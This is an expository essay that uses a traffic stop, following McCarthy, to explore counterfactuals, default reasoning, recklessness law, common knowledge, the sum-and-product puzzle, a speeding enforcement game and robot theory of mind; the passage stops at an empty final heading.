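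An earlier version of the traffic stop example appears in *The AI Uses of Counterfactuals* (1985), a draft from McCarthy's files. Someone beats a train to a level crossing and is then told that he would have died if another train had been coming on the other track. According to the draft, such a sentence can show that a strategy was inadequate. A strategy includes what a person would do in other circumstances, so somebody who checks the second track before racing the first train has a better strategy than somebody who doesn't look, even though both race the train when there is only one.

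The answer also depends on when the imagined car appears. Khoo's *Backtracking counterfactuals, revisited* begins with a case from Frank Jackson. Your friend Smith stands on the edge of a roof twenty storeys above solid concrete. It seems true that if he had jumped, he would have died. But someone who knows that Smith is sensible might reply that if he had jumped, there would have been a net, so he would have lived. This reply is a backtracking counterfactual, which changes what happened before the jump to explain the jump. In Khoo's theory, counterfactuals are about a restricted set of ways history could have gone from some past time, and context determines which time.

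If history changes only when the driver is already beside the BMW, the other car appears at the top of the hill from nowhere and he has no time to react. If history changes half a minute earlier, the other car has to drive up the far side first, and its headlights shine on the barn on the way. Real cars arrive the second way, which is a good reason to let the driver react. McCarthy thought the policeman's sentence was clear enough for the two men to communicate, but that they would probably disagree if they tried to define it more precisely.

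Suppose the driver is doing 75 mph, the BMW is doing 60, and he has to gain 40 metres to get past it. That takes about 6 seconds, during which he and an oncoming car doing 60 would together cover about 360 metres. He can see only 131 metres over the crest, so before he pulls out, the barn has to reveal any oncoming car within about 360 metres of him.

This matters if he also uses the other excuse McCarthy mentions, that he couldn't drop back because someone was right behind him. A glow that appeared halfway through the manoeuvre would then have been no use to him, so the two excuses are consistent only if he would have seen the glow on the barn before he began.

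### Pearl's questions

The journal that considered *Useful Counterfactuals* published its review discussion, in which Costello and McCarthy answered questions from Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causal models. Pearl assumed that a counterfactual keeps other things equal. He asked which things, and how a program could find the right coordinates in a given story. His own answer was to hold fixed the mechanisms, the rules by which some facts determine others, and he asked whether Costello and McCarthy would commit to this.

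Pearl's example was a firing squad. The captain gives the order, two riflemen shoot and the prisoner dies. Would the prisoner still be dead if the first rifleman hadn't shot? Pearl takes three steps:

- Abduction: from the prisoner's death, infer that the captain gave the order.
- Action: change the mechanism that made the first rifleman obey.
- Prediction: work out what follows from the changed mechanism and the inferred order.

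The second rifleman still obeys, so the prisoner is still dead.

On the hill, the policeman would first infer from the overtaking that the driver saw no glow, if he accepts that the driver follows his rule. Then he would suppose there was a car on the far side, leaving the barn and the rule unchanged. Finally, he would conclude that the driver sees a glow and stays back, if the barn works. So Pearl's method gives the driver's reading, provided the policeman's sentence requires only one change.

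But "if another car had come over the hill *when you passed*" might require two changes, that another car comes and that the driver overtakes regardless. If both are made, the collision follows on any road, including the flat one, so the sentence gives no reason for a ticket. *Backwards counterfactuals* (Rennick and McDonnell, 2025) uses the phrase "antecedent gluttony" in discussing how people who assert counterfactuals can mean more than they say.

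Pearl also doubted that there was a special class of useful counterfactuals. He thought all true ones were useful because they carry the same information as scientific laws. Ohm's law, for example, tells us what the voltage would have been if the current had been different. Costello and McCarthy replied with "If Caesar was in charge in Korea, he would have used catapults", from which it is hard to learn anything. They gave a probability of at least 0.8 that Pearl's firing squad example was useless in most Americans' daily lives. Pearl had complained that he couldn't follow their main example, which was about skiing. They said they had more experience of skiing than of firing squads, and doubted that Pearl was any different.

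They didn't answer his main question. A theorem in their paper connects their approach with Pearl's, but they agreed that it doesn't address where the coordinates or the mechanisms come from. The driver and the policeman disagree about this in a traffic stop. The driver says he has a rule about the barn. The policeman has seen him overtake once, which fits the rule but also fits having no rule.

Psychologists have some evidence about how people handle such questions when nobody tells them what to hold fixed. Lucas and Kemp write in *An improved probabilistic account of counterfactual reasoning* that people who assign blame often imagine that some events had been different and then consider what else would have changed. This is closer to the driver's reading than to one that changes a single fact and keeps the others fixed.

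*Counterfactual simulation in causal cognition* (Gerstenberg, 2024) reviews experiments with short animations. In one experiment, ball A hits ball B, which then either goes through a gate or misses it. One group judged whether A caused B to go through. Another group judged whether B would have missed if A hadn't been there. Across 18 animations, the two groups' average answers had a correlation of 0.96, where 1 would be a perfect match. The collision alone didn't explain the judgements. In two clips with identical collisions, people said that A had prevented B from going through the gate in one but not in the other, because in the other something would have blocked B anyway.

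People's eye movements suggest that they imagine the alternative. When they had to judge whether A was the cause, about a quarter of their eye movements before the collision went to the path that B would have taken without A, compared with 8% when they only had to judge what happened.

Gerstenberg's model works similarly for people. In one scenario, a blue figure moves a box out of the way and a red figure reaches a star in time. To measure blue's responsibility, the model removes blue and lets red choose another route instead of making it walk into the box. The other route may take too long. If people think about drivers in the same way, they will imagine the driver reacting to the glow. But all these judgements concern an outcome that the participants saw, whereas nothing happened on the hill. Gerstenberg also notes that blame depends on what a person intended and foresaw, as well as on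 their role in causing the outcome.

### What the policeman may assume

The policeman has probably never thought about the barn before the driver mentions it. The driver could have had other sources of information, such as a friend at the top of the hill with a phone, or a roadside mirror. Nobody could list them all, and it would be absurd to expect the policeman to rule out each one before he writes a ticket. A related difficulty in logical AI is the qualification problem, which is how to state all the conditions for an action. In McCarthy's example, a program for planning flights can easily include the condition that a passenger needs a ticket. The passenger also needs to be wearing clothes, but the program should leave this condition out unless it somehow comes up.

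The policeman can deal with unlisted sources by a default assumption. He starts with three sentences:

- The driver overtook just before the top of the hill.
- He knew that the road was clear only if he had some source of information besides his view of the road.
- Anyone who overtakes there without knowing that the road is clear is driving recklessly.

It doesn't follow yet that the driver was reckless, because the sentences leave room for a source that nobody has mentioned. Circumscription, the method that McCarthy hoped to use for showing what a robot doesn't know, adds the assumption that there are as few sources as the facts allow. If *a*(*p*) states the facts about a predicate *p*, its simplest form is

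*a*(*p*) and, for every *p*′, if *a*(*p*′) then not *p*′ < *p*.

Here *p*′ < *p* means that *p*′ applies only to things that *p* applies to, and not to all of them. The version needed for the hill also lets other predicates, in this case "knew" and "reckless", change as *p* shrinks. Nothing in the three sentences requires a source, so the smallest set of sources is empty. It follows that the driver didn't know, and was therefore reckless.

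If the policeman adds the sentence "The barn was a source", the smallest set contains the barn. He can then no longer conclude that the driver was reckless, but he can't rule it out either, because the driver might have had the barn in front of him and not looked at it.

McCarthy uses the barn as an example of elaboration tolerance, the ability of a theory to take in new facts by adding sentences instead of starting again. He contrasts this with a program for the puzzle about getting missionaries and cannibals across a river. If the program represents each position only by the numbers of missionaries, cannibals and boats on one bank, it has to be rebuilt to include the fact that the boat needs oars. A robot policeman that stored only "overtaking near a crest is reckless" would also have to be rebuilt to take the barn into account.

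Default assumptions can also fail badly. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin calculated the age of the Earth from how fast it was losing heat. He first got 98 million years and later 20 to 40 million, although geologists already had higher figures. McCarthy says that Kelvin's calculations were correct, but that he had assumed there were no sources of heat except those he knew about. Henri Becquerel discovered radioactivity only in 1896. (Geophysicists now think that Kelvin's bigger mistake was to ignore the slow circulation of rock inside the Earth, which was another fact he had left out.)

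The policeman is in a better position than Kelvin was, because he is talking to the person who would know about a missing source. Most drivers at most hills have no such source, and a driver who does can say so with much less effort than the policeman would need to look for it. The policeman can therefore reasonably assume that there was no barn until somebody mentions one.

When the driver does mention it, the policeman learns for certain only that the driver *says* the barn was a source. The default would be defeated by "The barn was a source", but the policeman has little reason to believe that, since a driver who wanted to avoid a ticket would say it whether or not the barn works. He hasn't shown that the excuse is false, either. "Tell that to the judge" commits him to neither view and leaves the question to someone who has time to hear witnesses and can ask whether anyone has tested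 the barn. McCarthy says that the policeman's theory recommended this reply, so the theory has to cover how to respond to a claim that he can't check.

The judge can't use the same default. In California, for example, reckless driving is a crime, so the prosecution has to prove it beyond reasonable doubt. Once the driver has given some evidence about the barn, an assumption that justifies a ticket may not be enough for a conviction.

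### What makes the overtaking reckless

California's Vehicle Code defines reckless driving as driving "in willful or wanton disregard for the safety of persons or property". Under the state's standard jury instructions, a person shows wanton disregard if he is aware that his actions present a substantial and unjustifiable risk of harm, and intentionally ignores that risk. A driver can be guilty without a collision or a second car. Because his guilt depends on what he was aware of, a judge has to take a third-person view of his knowledge.

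If the barn doesn't work, the driver knew he didn't know whether the road was clear and overtook anyway, which is very close to what the jury instruction describes. If the barn works, he knew the road was clear, so there was no risk of a head-on collision for him to ignore.

This remains true even if he would have overtaken whatever the barn showed. Such a driver has no rule about the barn, so the policeman's counterfactual is true of him on both readings. But on this occasion he did know that the road was clear. He should be kept off the roads, yet it is hard to say what risk he ignored that night. Judging him by the counterfactual therefore gives a different answer from judging him by what he knew, and the legal definition depends on what he knew.

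Not knowing doesn't necessarily make the driver reckless. Suppose the barn used to glow when a car was coming, but trees have since grown up in front of it and he hasn't noticed. He sees no glow and correctly concludes that the road is clear. He doesn't know that it is clear, because he would have concluded the same if a car had been coming. But he isn't ignoring a risk he is aware of, so he may be careless without being reckless. The four-state model leaves this driver out because it assumes that he is always right about the barn.

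Graham White, who also questioned Costello and McCarthy in the review, brought up an excuse that Donald Davidson had taken from J. L. Austin, "I didn't know that it was loaded." The speaker admits that he pointed the gun and pulled the trigger but denies knowing that he was thereby shooting somebody. White asked how their framework could deal with one event under two descriptions, and they didn't address that question in their published reply. A driver could similarly plead ignorance by saying that he hadn't noticed the hill, whereas the driver with the barn pleads knowledge. Either excuse may work, because a reckless driver is one who is aware of what he doesn't know.

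The law refers to a substantial risk, while the formal definition of knowledge allows no exceptions. Suppose, for example, that oncoming cars are spread out at random, with an average of one per mile. The driver needs 360 metres of clear road and can see 131, which leaves 229 metres that he can't see. The chance of at least one car in that stretch is 1 − e^(−229/1609), or about 13%.

Now suppose that the barn shows 95% of oncoming cars, because a few have no lights on or the driver misses the glow. If he sees no glow, the chance that a car is coming falls to

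(0.13 × 0.05) / (0.13 × 0.05 + 0.87) ≈ 0.007,

or about one in 130. The barn has removed most of the risk, but one chance in 130 of a head-on collision is still far too high for the sake of getting past a BMW. To bring it down to one in 10,000, the barn could miss only about one car in 1,500. So the driver needs something close to knowledge in the strict sense, and "I would probably have seen the headlights" is a poor excuse.

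The policeman could also choose a different ticket. Another section of the California code forbids drivers to cross to the left side of the road near the top of a hill if their view is so obstructed that an approaching vehicle would create a hazard. Like the policeman's sentence, that rule involves a hypothetical car, but it depends on the driver's view of the road, not on what he knew. The policeman can check the view by standing where the driver pulled out.

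## Knowledge about knowledge, and opponents who anticipate

Suppose the driver has a perfect speedometer and knows that he was doing exactly 75 mph. The policeman's radar shows 75 and, as before, may be wrong by up to 2 mph, so he knows that the speed was at least 73. Both men take this margin of error for granted. The driver can't see the radar's display, and for all he knows it shows 73. A policeman who saw 73 would know only that the speed was at least 71. So the driver knows only that the policeman knows the speed was at least 71.

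This is nested knowledge, or knowledge about knowledge. Each further level costs another 2 mph.

| Level | Who knows what | Speed is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The policeman knows | 73 |
| 2 | The driver knows that the policeman knows | 71 |
| 3 | The policeman knows that the driver knows that the policeman knows | 69 |
| 4 | The driver knows that the policeman knows that the driver knows that the policeman knows | 67 |
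| 5 | The policeman knows all of level 4 about the driver | 65 |

To see where the 65 comes from, write each possible state as (speed, reading) and move each time to a state that one of the men can't rule out:

(75, 75) → (73, 75) → (73, 71) → (69, 71) → (69, 67) → (65, 67).

The policeman can't tell the first two states apart because the reading is the same, and the driver can't tell the next two apart because the speed is the same. The chain continues, alternating between the two men, until it reaches a state in which the car is doing 65. So they don't have fifth-level knowledge that the car was going faster than 65, although both men know it and each knows that the other does.

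Halpern and Moses show that a fact is common knowledge exactly when it is true in every state reachable by any number of such steps. Here, 38 steps are enough to reach a state in which the car wasn't moving, so even the fact that it was moving isn't common knowledge.

### Saying it aloud

Now the policeman says, "I clocked you at 75." If he is truthful, and both men take that for granted too, they can rule out every state in which the reading wasn't 75. The states that remain have speeds from 73 to 77. The driver can tell these states apart and the policeman can't, but no chain of steps leads out of the set. It is now common knowledge that the radar showed 75 and that the speed was at least 73. The exact speed still isn't common knowledge, because the policeman doesn't know it.

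That sentence told the driver the reading, which he hadn't known. The policeman could have made "faster than 65" common knowledge just by saying "You were doing more than 65," even though the driver already knew that and knew that the policeman knew it.

Halpern and Moses use a puzzle to explain how such a sentence can be useful. A group of children can see the mud on each other's foreheads but not on their own. Suppose that only Alice and Bob are muddy. Their father announces that at least one child is muddy, which they can all already see, and then keeps asking whether anyone can prove that their own forehead is muddy. Alice and Bob both say no the first time and yes the second time. Alice reasons that if her forehead were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and said yes the first time.

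Without the announcement, they would go on saying no forever. Alice knows that somebody is muddy, because she can see Bob. But her own forehead might be clean, in which case Bob sees no mud and doesn't know that anybody is muddy. She would therefore learn nothing from his first "no". Secretly telling each child the same thing wouldn't have helped the father either, because Alice still wouldn't have known what Bob had heard.

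### Two generals and a messenger

Two muddy children need two levels of knowledge, and *k* muddy children need *k*. *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment* also describes the coordinated attack, a task for which no finite number of levels is enough. Two generals are camped on separate hills above an enemy. If both attack at once they will win, but if only one attacks he will lose. They can communicate only by a messenger, who normally takes an hour and may be captured on the way. On this night, the messenger gets through every time.

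General A sends the message "Let's attack at dawn." When it arrives, B knows the plan, but A doesn't know that B knows, so A won't attack. B sends the messenger back with an acknowledgement. Now A knows that B knows, but B doesn't know whether the acknowledgement arrived, so B won't attack. Each message that gets through adds one level of knowledge, as each step in the radar example took away 2 mph, but there is always another level to reach.

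A short proof shows that no scheme can help. Suppose some scheme guarantees a joint attack after a certain number of messages, and take the smallest number that works. Whoever sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the scheme guarantees that the generals attack together, the other general must attack even if the message doesn't arrive. But then the last message was unnecessary, and a smaller number would have worked. That leaves only zero messages, in which case B has never heard of the plan.

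Halpern and Moses prove that whenever the generals attack under a correct scheme, it must be common knowledge that they are attacking. They also prove that if messages can get lost, sending them can't make anything common knowledge that wouldn't have become so anyway. (If both generals have the same perfect clock, for example, it can become common knowledge without any messages that it is five o'clock.) So the generals never attack if they insist on a guarantee that they will attack together, though they can easily coordinate if they accept a high probability instead.

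A policeman who posts the ticket is in General A's position, since he doesn't know whether the driver has received it. If the driver signs for it, the driver doesn't know whether the receipt reached the policeman. This rarely matters for a ticket, because they don't have to act at the same time.

### Small delays and a tall mast

Strictly, speech has the same problem. Suppose every message arrives within a second but doesn't show when it was sent. One second after sending a message, Alice knows that Bob has it. Bob doesn't know when she sent it, so Alice must wait another second to be sure he knows that she knows. Each further level of knowledge takes another second, so they never reach common knowledge. Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1996) point out in *Common knowledge revisited* that an uncertainty of even a nanosecond would also prevent it. Since nobody can say exactly how long a driver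 takes to hear and understand a sentence, saying "I clocked you at 75" doesn't strictly make anything common knowledge.

They suggest modelling time more coarsely. If a model treats "the policeman speaks and the driver hears" as a single moment, the reading becomes common knowledge at that moment. This is acceptable if what the two men have to do works out equally well in a finer model. For example, the muddy children give the right answers even if each needs 8 to 10 milliseconds to take in what their father says, as long as no child hears another's answer before giving his own. The coarse model would mislead anyone who required the children to answer at exactly the same time.

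*Common Knowledge, Regained* (Gonczarowski and Moses, 2023) changes the definition instead, basing it on what each person knows when a certain event happens to him. When the policeman speaks, he knows that the driver, on hearing him, will know that the policeman knew the reading when he spoke, and so on without end. Under this definition, the reading does become common knowledge. So do the contents of a note that a carrier pigeon takes seven or eight hours to deliver, provided that the pigeon always arrives. The new definition can't solve the original generals' problem, because their messenger may be captured.

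Differences in perception raise a separate difficulty. *Uncommon Knowledge* (Lederman 2017) describes two perfect reasoners on a game show who look at a toy boat with a mast 300 cm tall. They win money if both press a button and the mast is taller than 100 cm, which it obviously is. But people see heights slightly differently. If the mast looks 300 cm tall to one of them, then for all he knows it looks 299 cm tall to the other. If it did, then for all she would know it looks 298 cm tall to him. After 200 such steps, the height reaches 100 cm. So it isn't common knowledge that the mast is taller than 100 cm, even though it is in plain view of both.

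This is the radar example with two imprecise instruments, one in each person's head. Lederman concludes that people never have or even approximate common knowledge, even of what they have just told each other. Bozdag and Roy (2025) accept that the endless chain breaks in his example, even for ideal reasoners, but reply that the height of the mast can still be common knowledge in David Lewis's original sense, which doesn't require the chain to hold.

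Lederman's argument works less well for a spoken number than for a mast, because a slight difference in sound doesn't normally lead one person to hear "seventy-five" and another "seventy-four". But the driver might mishear the number altogether if a lorry went by, and an observer who counts that as possible has to say that the reading isn't common knowledge. As with the single radar, the answer depends on which states the observer includes.

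No actual driver works through five levels anyway. In *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026) asked people about stories in which, for example, two neighbours both see a car crash in front of them. On average, participants were 88% confident that a character knew about such an event. Their confidence was 76% for beliefs with two levels of nesting and 73% for six. Participants were much less willing to ascribe the deeper beliefs when only one character knew about the other. Asked whether beliefs nested to any depth would be justified, 63% said yes for public events and 23% when the information was one-sided.

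So people seem to infer deep mutual knowledge from the fact that something happened in the open, without counting levels. The 23% were wrong, which may help explain why people sometimes act as if something were public when it isn't.

### Mr. S and Mr. P

McCarthy wanted a program that could reason about conversations like these. *Formalization of Two Puzzles Involving Knowledge* (McCarthy, 1981) uses a puzzle that he later traced to the Dutch mathematician Hans Freudenthal. Somebody chooses two whole numbers from 2 to 99, which may be equal, and tells Mr. S their sum and Mr. P their product. Mr. P says that he doesn't know the numbers. Mr. S says that he knew Mr. P didn't know, and that he doesn't know them either. Mr. P says that now he knows them, and Mr. S says that now he does too. The puzzle is to find the two numbers.

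Mr. P would have known the two numbers from the start if only one permitted pair had his product. For example, a product of 35 could come only from 5 and 7. Mr. S was sure that Mr. P didn't know the numbers, so no permitted pair that adds up to Mr. S's sum can have a product like that.

This rules out every sum above 54. Any sum from 55 to 152 might be 53 plus another permitted number, and Mr. P would have recognised that pair because 53 is prime and twice 53 is over 99. The same argument with the prime 97 rules out sums from 99 to 196. The sums 197 and 198 each come from only one pair, which Mr. S would have recognised.

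Among the smaller sums, every even one is the sum of two primes, and so is every odd one that is 2 more than a prime. Mr. P can identify the two numbers from any product of two primes, so these sums are also ruled out. That leaves 11, 17, 23, 27, 29, 35, 37, 41, 47, 51 and 53. But 51 might be 17 + 34, and Mr. P would recognise that product too, because the only other way to get it is 2 × 289, which is out of range. Ruling out 51 leaves ten possible sums.

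Mr. P can follow this reasoning too. When he says he now knows the numbers, exactly one pair with his product must have a sum on the list. Suppose the sum is 17.

| Pair | Product | Another pair with this product and a sum on the list |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 15 | 30 | 5 and 6 (sum 11) |
| 3 and 14 | 42 | 2 and 21 (sum 23) |
| 4 and 13 | 52 | None |
| 5 and 12 | 60 | 3 and 20 (sum 23) |
| 6 and 11 | 66 | 2 and 33 (sum 35) |
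| 7 and 10 | 70 | 2 and 35 (sum 37) |
| 8 and 9 | 72 | 3 and 24 (sum 27) |

The only other pair with a product of 52 is 2 and 26, and their sum, 28, isn't on the list. So if the sum is 17, Mr. P can know the numbers only if they are 4 and 13, and then Mr. S knows them too.

The last step is to check that Mr. S couldn't have worked out the numbers from any other sum. All ten sums are odd. If one number is a power of 2 and the other is an odd prime, no other pair with the same product has an odd sum, so Mr. P would know the numbers. The sums 11, 23, 27, 35, 37 and 47 can each be split in this way at least twice (11 is 4 + 7 and also 8 + 3), so Mr. S couldn't tell which split was right. The sums 29, 41 and 53 can each be split in this way only once, but each has at least one other split that Mr. P would recognise (4 + 25, 16 + 25 and 5 + 48). For example, the only other pair with the same product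 as 4 and 25 and an odd sum is 5 and 20, and their sum, 25, isn't on the list. The numbers are therefore 4 and 13.

### What the puzzle demands of a formalism

The arithmetic is easy to program, but deriving it from the conversation is hard. McCarthy found that he needed to express four things to do this.

When Mr. P says that he knows the numbers, he doesn't say what they are, so a program can't represent this as his knowing some particular sentence. McCarthy uses the same test as Moore, by which Mr. P knows what the numbers are if they are the same in every world he can't rule out. McCarthy's basic relation, A(*w*₁, *w*₂, person, time), holds when the person in world *w*₁ can't rule out *w*₂ at that time.

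Not knowing takes more work. From "Mr. S knows the sum" it doesn't follow that he knows nothing else, since he might have peeked. McCarthy therefore adds an axiom that for every pair with the right sum, there is a world possible for Mr. S in which those are the numbers. There are 4,851 permitted pairs, so it helps to have a language that can say this about all of them at once. (McCarthy's figure of 4,753 leaves out the 98 pairs of equal numbers.)

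The puzzle also assumes that both men know the rules, know that the other knows them, and so on. McCarthy handles this joint knowledge by inventing a third person, SP. SP considers possible every world that Mr. S or Mr. P considers possible, every world that either man would consider possible in one of those worlds, and so on. SP therefore knows only what both men know jointly. In a similar puzzle about three wise men who can't see the spots on their own foreheads, McCarthy gave the invented person a white spot too, and admitted that he did so to repair a proof that the computer wouldn't accept.

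Finally, knowledge changes as people speak. Mr. P truthfully says that he doesn't know the numbers, but two remarks later he knows them. McCarthy therefore gives each possibility a time. When somebody learns something, only the worlds in which it was true remain possible for him. Ma Xiwen of Peking University corrected the axioms and used a proof-checking program to show that they reduce the conversation to a condition on the two numbers.

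McCarthy used possible worlds for all this instead of his own method of concepts, because he hadn't worked out how to use that method to describe learning.

The traffic stop example requires all four. A policeman often begins by asking "Do you know how fast you were going?", which is a question about knowing what, and the answer "no" is informative. The radar example depends on the driver not knowing the reading and on both men jointly knowing the radar's margin of error. The policeman's announcement then changes what each of them knows.

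But Mr. S and Mr. P have no reason to lie, so a listener can keep only the worlds in which their statements were true. The same rule works for a driver who admits to 75, since few drivers exaggerate their speed to a policeman, but it fails for the excuse about the barn. To decide how much to believe, the policeman has to consider what the driver wants as well as what the driver knows.

### Clerks and speeders

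In his 1977 lecture, McCarthy distinguished two situations in which a robot deals with people. In the first, it can treat them as machines with known responses. A shop clerk will hand over goods for their price, and a professor will grade work by its quality. Neither would welcome a customer or student who studied his goals to get a better deal, and McCarthy remarks that people in such cases usually prefer to be treated as machines. He later added that even a three-year-old can predict what a clerk will do without knowing what an employee is.

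In other situations the robot has to work out what people want and predict what they will do to get it. If they bargain, it also faces the problems of game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on each other. The robot may have to reason about what people know even when it can treat them as machines. For example, an airline clerk will tell anyone who asks about the flights, so a traveller can treat him as a machine while relying on what he knows.

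A driver who has been waved down is mostly like the clerk, since he will nearly always stop and show his licence. A driver deciding whether to speed is different. The political scientist George Tsebelis argued in 1989 that it is a mistake to treat this choice as a response to a fixed risk of getting caught. He called the mistake the Robinson Crusoe fallacy because it treats a contest with another person as a problem faced alone on an island.

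A small game shows what he meant. A driver gains 1 by speeding if there is no patrol and loses 4 if a patrol catches him. The police lose 1 by patrolling and gain 5 by catching a speeder, for a net gain of 4. Each side chooses without seeing the other's choice.

| | Police patrol | Police stay away |
|---|---|---|
| Driver speeds | Driver −4, police +4 | Driver +1, police 0 |
| Driver keeps to the limit | Driver 0, police −1 | Driver 0, police 0 |

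No square of this table is stable. If the driver speeds, the police want to patrol. If they patrol, he wants to slow down. If he slows down, they want to stay away, and then he wants to speed. The only equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies where neither side can do better by changing only its own, has both sides choosing at random.

Let *q* be the probability of a patrol and *s* the probability that the driver speeds. The driver mixes his choices only if speeding and not speeding are equally good for him:

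(1 − *q*) × 1 − *q* × 4 = 0, so *q* = 1/5.

The police mix theirs only if patrolling pays for itself exactly:

*s* × 5 − 1 = 0, so *s* = 1/5.

Now raise the driver's loss to 9. Someone who treats drivers as machines will leave the patrols at 1/5 and calculate that speeding is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 to a driver, so that nobody will speed. But then the patrols catch nobody, and the police have a reason to stop paying for them. In the new equilibrium,

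(1 − *q*) × 1 − *q* × 9 = 0, so *q* = 1/10.

The equation for *s* doesn't contain the fine, so speeding stays at 1/5. The larger fine only halves the patrols, which saves money for whoever pays for them. To reduce speeding in this model, the government would have to change what the *police* gain or lose. If a catch were worth 10 to them, speeding would fall to 1/10.

### Why a higher fine might still work

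The model's prediction depends on the police cutting their patrols. Suppose instead that cameras replace the patrols and cover 15% of journeys whatever drivers do. At the old fine, speeding is worth 0.85 − 0.15 × 4 = 0.25, so drivers speed. At the new one it is worth 0.85 − 0.15 × 9 = −0.5, so they stop. A planner who treats drivers as machines gets the right answer here, because the coverage stays at 15% even when drivers stop speeding.

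The police may also announce how often they will patrol and stick to it. Suppose each speeding driver costs them an extra 0.75 in accidents, whether or not they catch him. This doesn't change the original game, because patrolling can't affect that cost once the driver has chosen, but it matters if drivers know the patrol rate before they choose. If a caught driver loses 4, the police can stop all speeding by patrolling just over 1/5 of the time, at a cost of about 0.2. They do slightly better by patrolling just under 1/5 of the time and letting everyone speed, because they gain about 0.8 from catching people and lose 0.75 to accidents. If a caught driver loses 9, stopping all speeding costs only about 0.1, while letting everyone speed would gain them 0.4 and cost 0.75. They therefore stop it, so the higher fine works. This result depends on the police valuing catching speeders this much,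 as does Tsebelis's.

William Bianco and Peter Ordeshook objected in 1990 that a single encounter between two players may be too simple a model, since police and drivers meet repeatedly. It is also unclear how the players reach the equilibrium. At a patrol rate of 1/5, a driver does equally well whether he speeds always, never or one time in five, so he has no reason to choose one in five. The figure makes more sense as the outcome of a long adjustment. When the fine goes up, drivers slow down at first, and speeding recovers only if the police notice and cut their patrols, and drivers then notice the cut.

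In laboratory games with this structure, people also respond to their own rewards more than the equilibrium predicts. Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt reported in 2001 that when they greatly raised one player's reward for one option, almost everyone in that role chose it, though the equilibrium predicted no increase. A driver who reacts to a bigger fine in the same way will slow down.

In a 2016 meta-analysis, Rune Elvik pooled the results of earlier studies of real traffic fines and found that higher fines were associated with only small changes in the number of violations. Violations fell somewhat when fines rose by up to about 100%, but not when they rose by more. The evidence is weak because few studies were available and most did little to rule out other causes.

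Tsebelis's model predicts the lack of any effect from the largest increases, but not the fall after moderate ones. The lack of effect doesn't prove him right, though, because drivers may not know what the fine is, or officers may let people off when the penalty seems too harsh. His model's more distinctive prediction is that the police will patrol less after fines go up. Testing it would require records of patrols as well as of drivers' speeds.

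## How well machines judge what others know

In 2006, McCarthy suggested that overtaking might take some awareness of other minds. None of DARPA's contests had allowed overtaking by then, but the next one, the Urban Challenge of November 2007, did. It put eleven driverless vehicles on the streets of a disused air base in California, along with about fifty cars driven by people. MIT's vehicle passed Cornell's, which had been stopping and starting, and pulled back in just as Cornell's moved off again. They collided at low speed. Engineers from both teams studied the logs and listed "failure to anticipate vehicle intent" among the causes, along with trouble detecting slow-moving vehicles.

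Psychologists use the term "theory of mind" for the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend. They have mostly tested it on beliefs, because an experimenter can control what each character in a story has seen.

### The false-belief task

In one test, children hear that Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and that Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. They then have to say where Sally will look for it when she comes back. Most children get this right from the age of about four, while younger ones tend to say the box. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced the method in 1983, using a story about a boy and some chocolate.

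The test works only if Sally's belief is false. If Anne had left the marble alone, a child could give the right answer by saying where the marble is, without thinking about Sally.

In a harder version, Sally secretly watches through a window. She knows where the marble is, but Anne thinks Sally still believes it is in the basket. Anne's mistake is about a belief, so this is a second-order task.

*Beyond Theory of Mind in Robotics* (2026) objects that the task led the field to treat understanding another agent as working out what is in its mind just by watching its behaviour. The test does work this way, but at a traffic stop the policeman can also ask the driver. He still needs some idea of what the driver could have seen to decide whether to believe the answer.

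### A robot that tracks who saw what

*Implementing Theory of Mind on a Robot Using Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (Dissing and Bolander, 2020) describes a robot that passes the task with real people. Two people stand behind a table with three coloured cubes and three lidded boxes. They move the cubes around and walk in and out, and anyone can then ask the robot who believes what.

Dynamic epistemic logic describes what agents believe and how events change those beliefs. Bolander had proposed it for false-belief tasks two years earlier in *Seeing is Believing*. A model consists of possible worlds, one marked as the actual world, with arrows between them for each person. A person believes whatever is true in all the worlds that his arrows lead to from the actual world. Unlike the possible states in the formal definition of knowledge, these worlds don't have to include the actual one, so he can be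 wrong.

After each event, the robot updates its model as follows:

- It makes two copies of the model. It leaves the first as it was and applies the event to the second, which now contains the actual world.
- For people who saw the event, arrows that start in the second copy stay there.
- For everyone else, arrows that start in the second copy lead to the first, where nothing has happened.
- It deletes any worlds that can't be reached from the actual one.

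For Sally and Anne, now called A and B, this gives:

| Event | Who sees it | Where the cube is | A believes | B believes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A puts the cube in box 1 | A and B | Box 1 | Box 1 | Box 1 |
| A leaves the room | A and B | Box 1 | Box 1 | Box 1 |
| B takes the cube out | B | No box | Box 1 | No box |
| B puts it in box 2 | B | Box 2 | Box 1 | Box 2 |

The model has one world until B takes the cube out and two after that. The robot finds out where A believes the cube is by following A's arrow from the actual world and reading off "box 1". It finds out where B thinks A believes the cube is by following B's arrow first and then A's. Longer chains work the same way, so there is no built-in limit on how deeply beliefs can be nested.

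Detecting the events was the harder engineering problem. The robot, a humanoid called Pepper, used two cameras on tripods, and each cube and box had a printed marker. If a cube someone was holding disappeared at the opening of a box, the robot recorded that this person had put it inside.

Dissing and Bolander ran 25 trials with 50 people who were unfamiliar with the robot, and it identified their false beliefs every time. But in most trials the robot missed at least one action, often because someone moved a cube too fast for the cameras, and the experimenters asked the person to repeat it. The result therefore measures how well the robot reasons about beliefs once its perception errors have been corrected.

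They also designed a new second-order task on paper and then acted it out in front of the robot. The cube starts in box 1, and A, B and C are all present. A leaves, then B moves the cube to box 2 and leaves. C moves it back to box 1. Then A returns, moves it to box 2 and leaves again. Ten updates could have produced 1,024 worlds, but only four were left after the deletions. The robot correctly answered that A believes the cube is in box 2, and that A believes B believes it is in box 1.

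B also believes that the cube is in box 2, but is right only by luck. B put it there, and two other people have since moved it away and back. This is a Gettier case, like the radar reading that came from the lorry. The robot's logic represents only belief, so it can't distinguish A, who knows where the cube is, from B, who doesn't.

The robot can use its model to help people. If someone says he has come for the red cube, the robot tells him where it is only if he doesn't already believe it is there. If he reaches for a box that he wrongly believes contains a cube, the robot tells him where the cube has gone. Otherwise it says nothing.

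### What the robot can't represent

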